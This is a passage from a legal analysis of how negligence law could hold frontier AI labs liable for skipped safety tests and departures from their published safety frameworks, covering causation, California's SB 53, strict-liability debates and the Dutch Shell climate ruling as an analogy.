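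The rivals' practice is most useful for proving breach, because it shows that the test was possible and affordable and that most of the lab's competitors thought it worth doing. The lab could answer that it used a better test, or that it had good reason to think its model too weak to be dangerous, and a jury would have to decide. If only one rival ran the test, the warehouse company would have a harder case but could still win, because the tug owner lost even though only one company supplied radios.

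Causation is the hardest part. The company has to show that the criminal used the model, that the skipped test would have revealed the danger, that the lab would then have blocked the requests or held the model back, and that this would have stopped the attack. The lab could argue that the criminal would have used a different model. If the lab had released the model's weights for anyone to download, there might be no record that the criminal used it.

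Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, gives the example of missing warnings. It is hard to prove that an injured person would have obeyed a warning they never received, so many courts presume that they would have. He also cites *Zuchowicz*, a 1998 case about a woman who developed a fatal lung disease after taking twice the maximum dose of a drug. The court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. A judge who followed this approach might let the warehouse company's case go to a jury with fairly little evidence of causation.

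The spoiled medicine is property damage, which negligence law covers. If the attack had only delayed deliveries and driven away some customers, the company would probably recover nothing, because negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses.

Now suppose the lab had published a framework promising to run this test and to withhold any model that failed until the lab had blocked the dangerous requests. The framework would be evidence that the lab had foreseen this danger, which would help establish a duty of care. If the warehouse's software supplier had relied on the promise, the company could also argue that the lab had undertaken to protect it.

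To prove breach, a plaintiff could use the framework to show that the lab itself had considered the test necessary. American courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence rather than as the legal standard, partly because a cautious company would otherwise be easier to sue than a careless one. But if the lab were large enough for California's SB 53 to apply, departing from its framework would also violate a statute. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an unexcused violation of a statute is negligence in itself if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and the victim is among the people it is designed to protect.

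The company probably couldn't use SB 53 in this way. The law is aimed at catastrophes, so a court might decide that legislators weren't trying to prevent a $3 million loss. They also left enforcement to the Attorney General, although that doesn't necessarily stop a court from using the statute as a measure of reasonable care.

The framework might help the company most with causation, because it sets out what the lab would have done if the model had failed the test, which the company would otherwise have to guess. The company would still have to show that the test would have caught the problem and that the criminal had no easy alternative. A promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" would hardly help, because the lab could say it would have considered them and released the model anyway. The framework wouldn't help prove damage.

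### Can a few labs have a custom?

No court appears to have held a lab negligent for departing from a frontier safety standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law. That is right in the sense that a jury can consider the standards, but it can also decide that they don't matter.

Common practice is hard to rely on as a standard when there are so few frontier labs. If five labs run a test and two drop it, a clear majority practice has nearly disappeared, and the other three have less to lose by dropping it too. Under the T. J. Hooper rule, a judge or jury can still find the whole industry careless. But they would need expert help, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the labs.

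Practice also changes quickly. A court must judge what was reasonable when the lab released the model, but the trial may come years later, and most cases settle without a ruling. Labs also test for the same danger in quite different ways, so proving that most competitors run a particular evaluation would be harder than the warehouse example suggests.

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that negligence law should support regulation rather than replace it. They like that courts can judge each case on its facts without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, and that an industry would find it harder to influence courts in many states than to influence a single agency. But a lab can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make it guard against the largest disasters. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees that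 liability should play a supporting role. He thinks it deals most directly with the central problem of frontier AI.

Weil also favours strict liability, under which a lab would pay for certain harms however careful it had been, so common practice would matter much less. One of his arguments, as Ramakrishnan describes it, is that negligence can't deal with dangerous behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because the lab didn't fail to take any reasonable precaution.

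Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In a 2014 case against the drug company Wyeth, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a manufacturer is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This seems the most promising legal route to a duty to stop. Although the labs have weakened their promises to pause, a court could still find that a reasonable lab would have held a particular model back.

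Negligence law would do much less to enforce the promise to publish a framework, which has the best record of the six, because a missing document seldom injures anyone. The promises to test models and to secure their weights are better candidates, because a failure in either can lead fairly directly to harm. Outsiders can't currently tell what security is normal among labs, but lawyers in a negligence case could demand the records.

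### Would labs promise less?

Like SB 53, negligence law gives a lab's lawyers a reason to keep its framework vague. It may also give them a reason to discourage testing. Ramakrishnan explains that a company's research into the risks of its own product can help victims prove causation. The research can also show that the company knew about the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. He considers this a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits, because the public depends on the labs to discover the risks.

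But a lab also needs test results to defend itself. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging, as Florida later did, that it had rushed the testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough tests and pointed to the results it had published. In every case Ramakrishnan found, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

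He uses an example to show why this defence matters. Suppose a lab with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the lab, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a lab that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had been careful, and would then owe nothing. The lab's lawyers can therefore tell its executives that following best practice offers some protection against ruin.

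As a result, labs will probably want to match their rivals' testing but be wary of promising more. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or make such records count in a company's favour. SB 53 already requires some investigation and documentation.

### How Dutch courts used soft law against Shell

Courts in the Netherlands have gone further and used non-binding international standards to define a company's legal duties. The Dutch Civil Code makes it unlawful to act "in conflict with what is generally accepted according to unwritten law", as translated in *The Power of Open Norms* (Kampourakis, 2021). The environmental group Milieudefensie and others used this provision to sue Shell over its carbon emissions. They sought a court order requiring Shell to cut its emissions before more harm occurred, rather than compensation.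 An ordinary American claim for damages can't produce such an order.

Milieudefensie relied partly on non-binding standards that Shell had endorsed: the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, the UN Global Compact, and the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. In May 2021 the District Court in The Hague interpreted the unwritten standard of care using climate science and the international consensus that companies must respect human rights. According to *The verdict*, Milieudefensie's English version of the judgment, the court ordered Shell to cut its group's net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. Shell had to achieve this result for its own activities and make a significant effort to do so for its suppliers and customers.

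The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order but kept the duty. The judges held that companies like Shell, which contribute heavily to climate change and have the power to help limit it, must reduce their emissions even where no regulation requires them to. They based this partly on the international instruments, including the UN principles and OECD guidelines "to which Shell has subscribed", and partly on human rights law and the severity of the danger.

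The judges could not decide how large the reduction should be. Shell already planned substantial cuts in the emissions from its own operations, and the court saw no sign that it was about to breach its duty on those. Most of the emissions came from customers burning Shell's products, and the judges found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which an individual company should reduce them. They also doubted that an order would work, because other companies could sell the same fuel instead. The court refused a specific order partly for that reason, but it left Shell's general duty in place. The labs make a similar argument when they say that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone.

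Milieudefensie appealed, arguing that a duty without a target is too weak, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. Shell says the judges will review whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

If the appeal court's reasoning survives, a claimant could make a similar argument against a lab that accepted the Seoul commitments. A Dutch court might hold that the lab has a duty to limit severe risks but decline to say which capabilities are too dangerous, since there is even less agreement about that than about emissions. The lab's own framework might help answer that question if it contained precise thresholds. But the Seoul text is a much weaker basis for a duty than the decades of climate science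 and large body of human rights law behind the case against Shell. Shell also had its headquarters in the Netherlands when the case began, while most leading labs are American.
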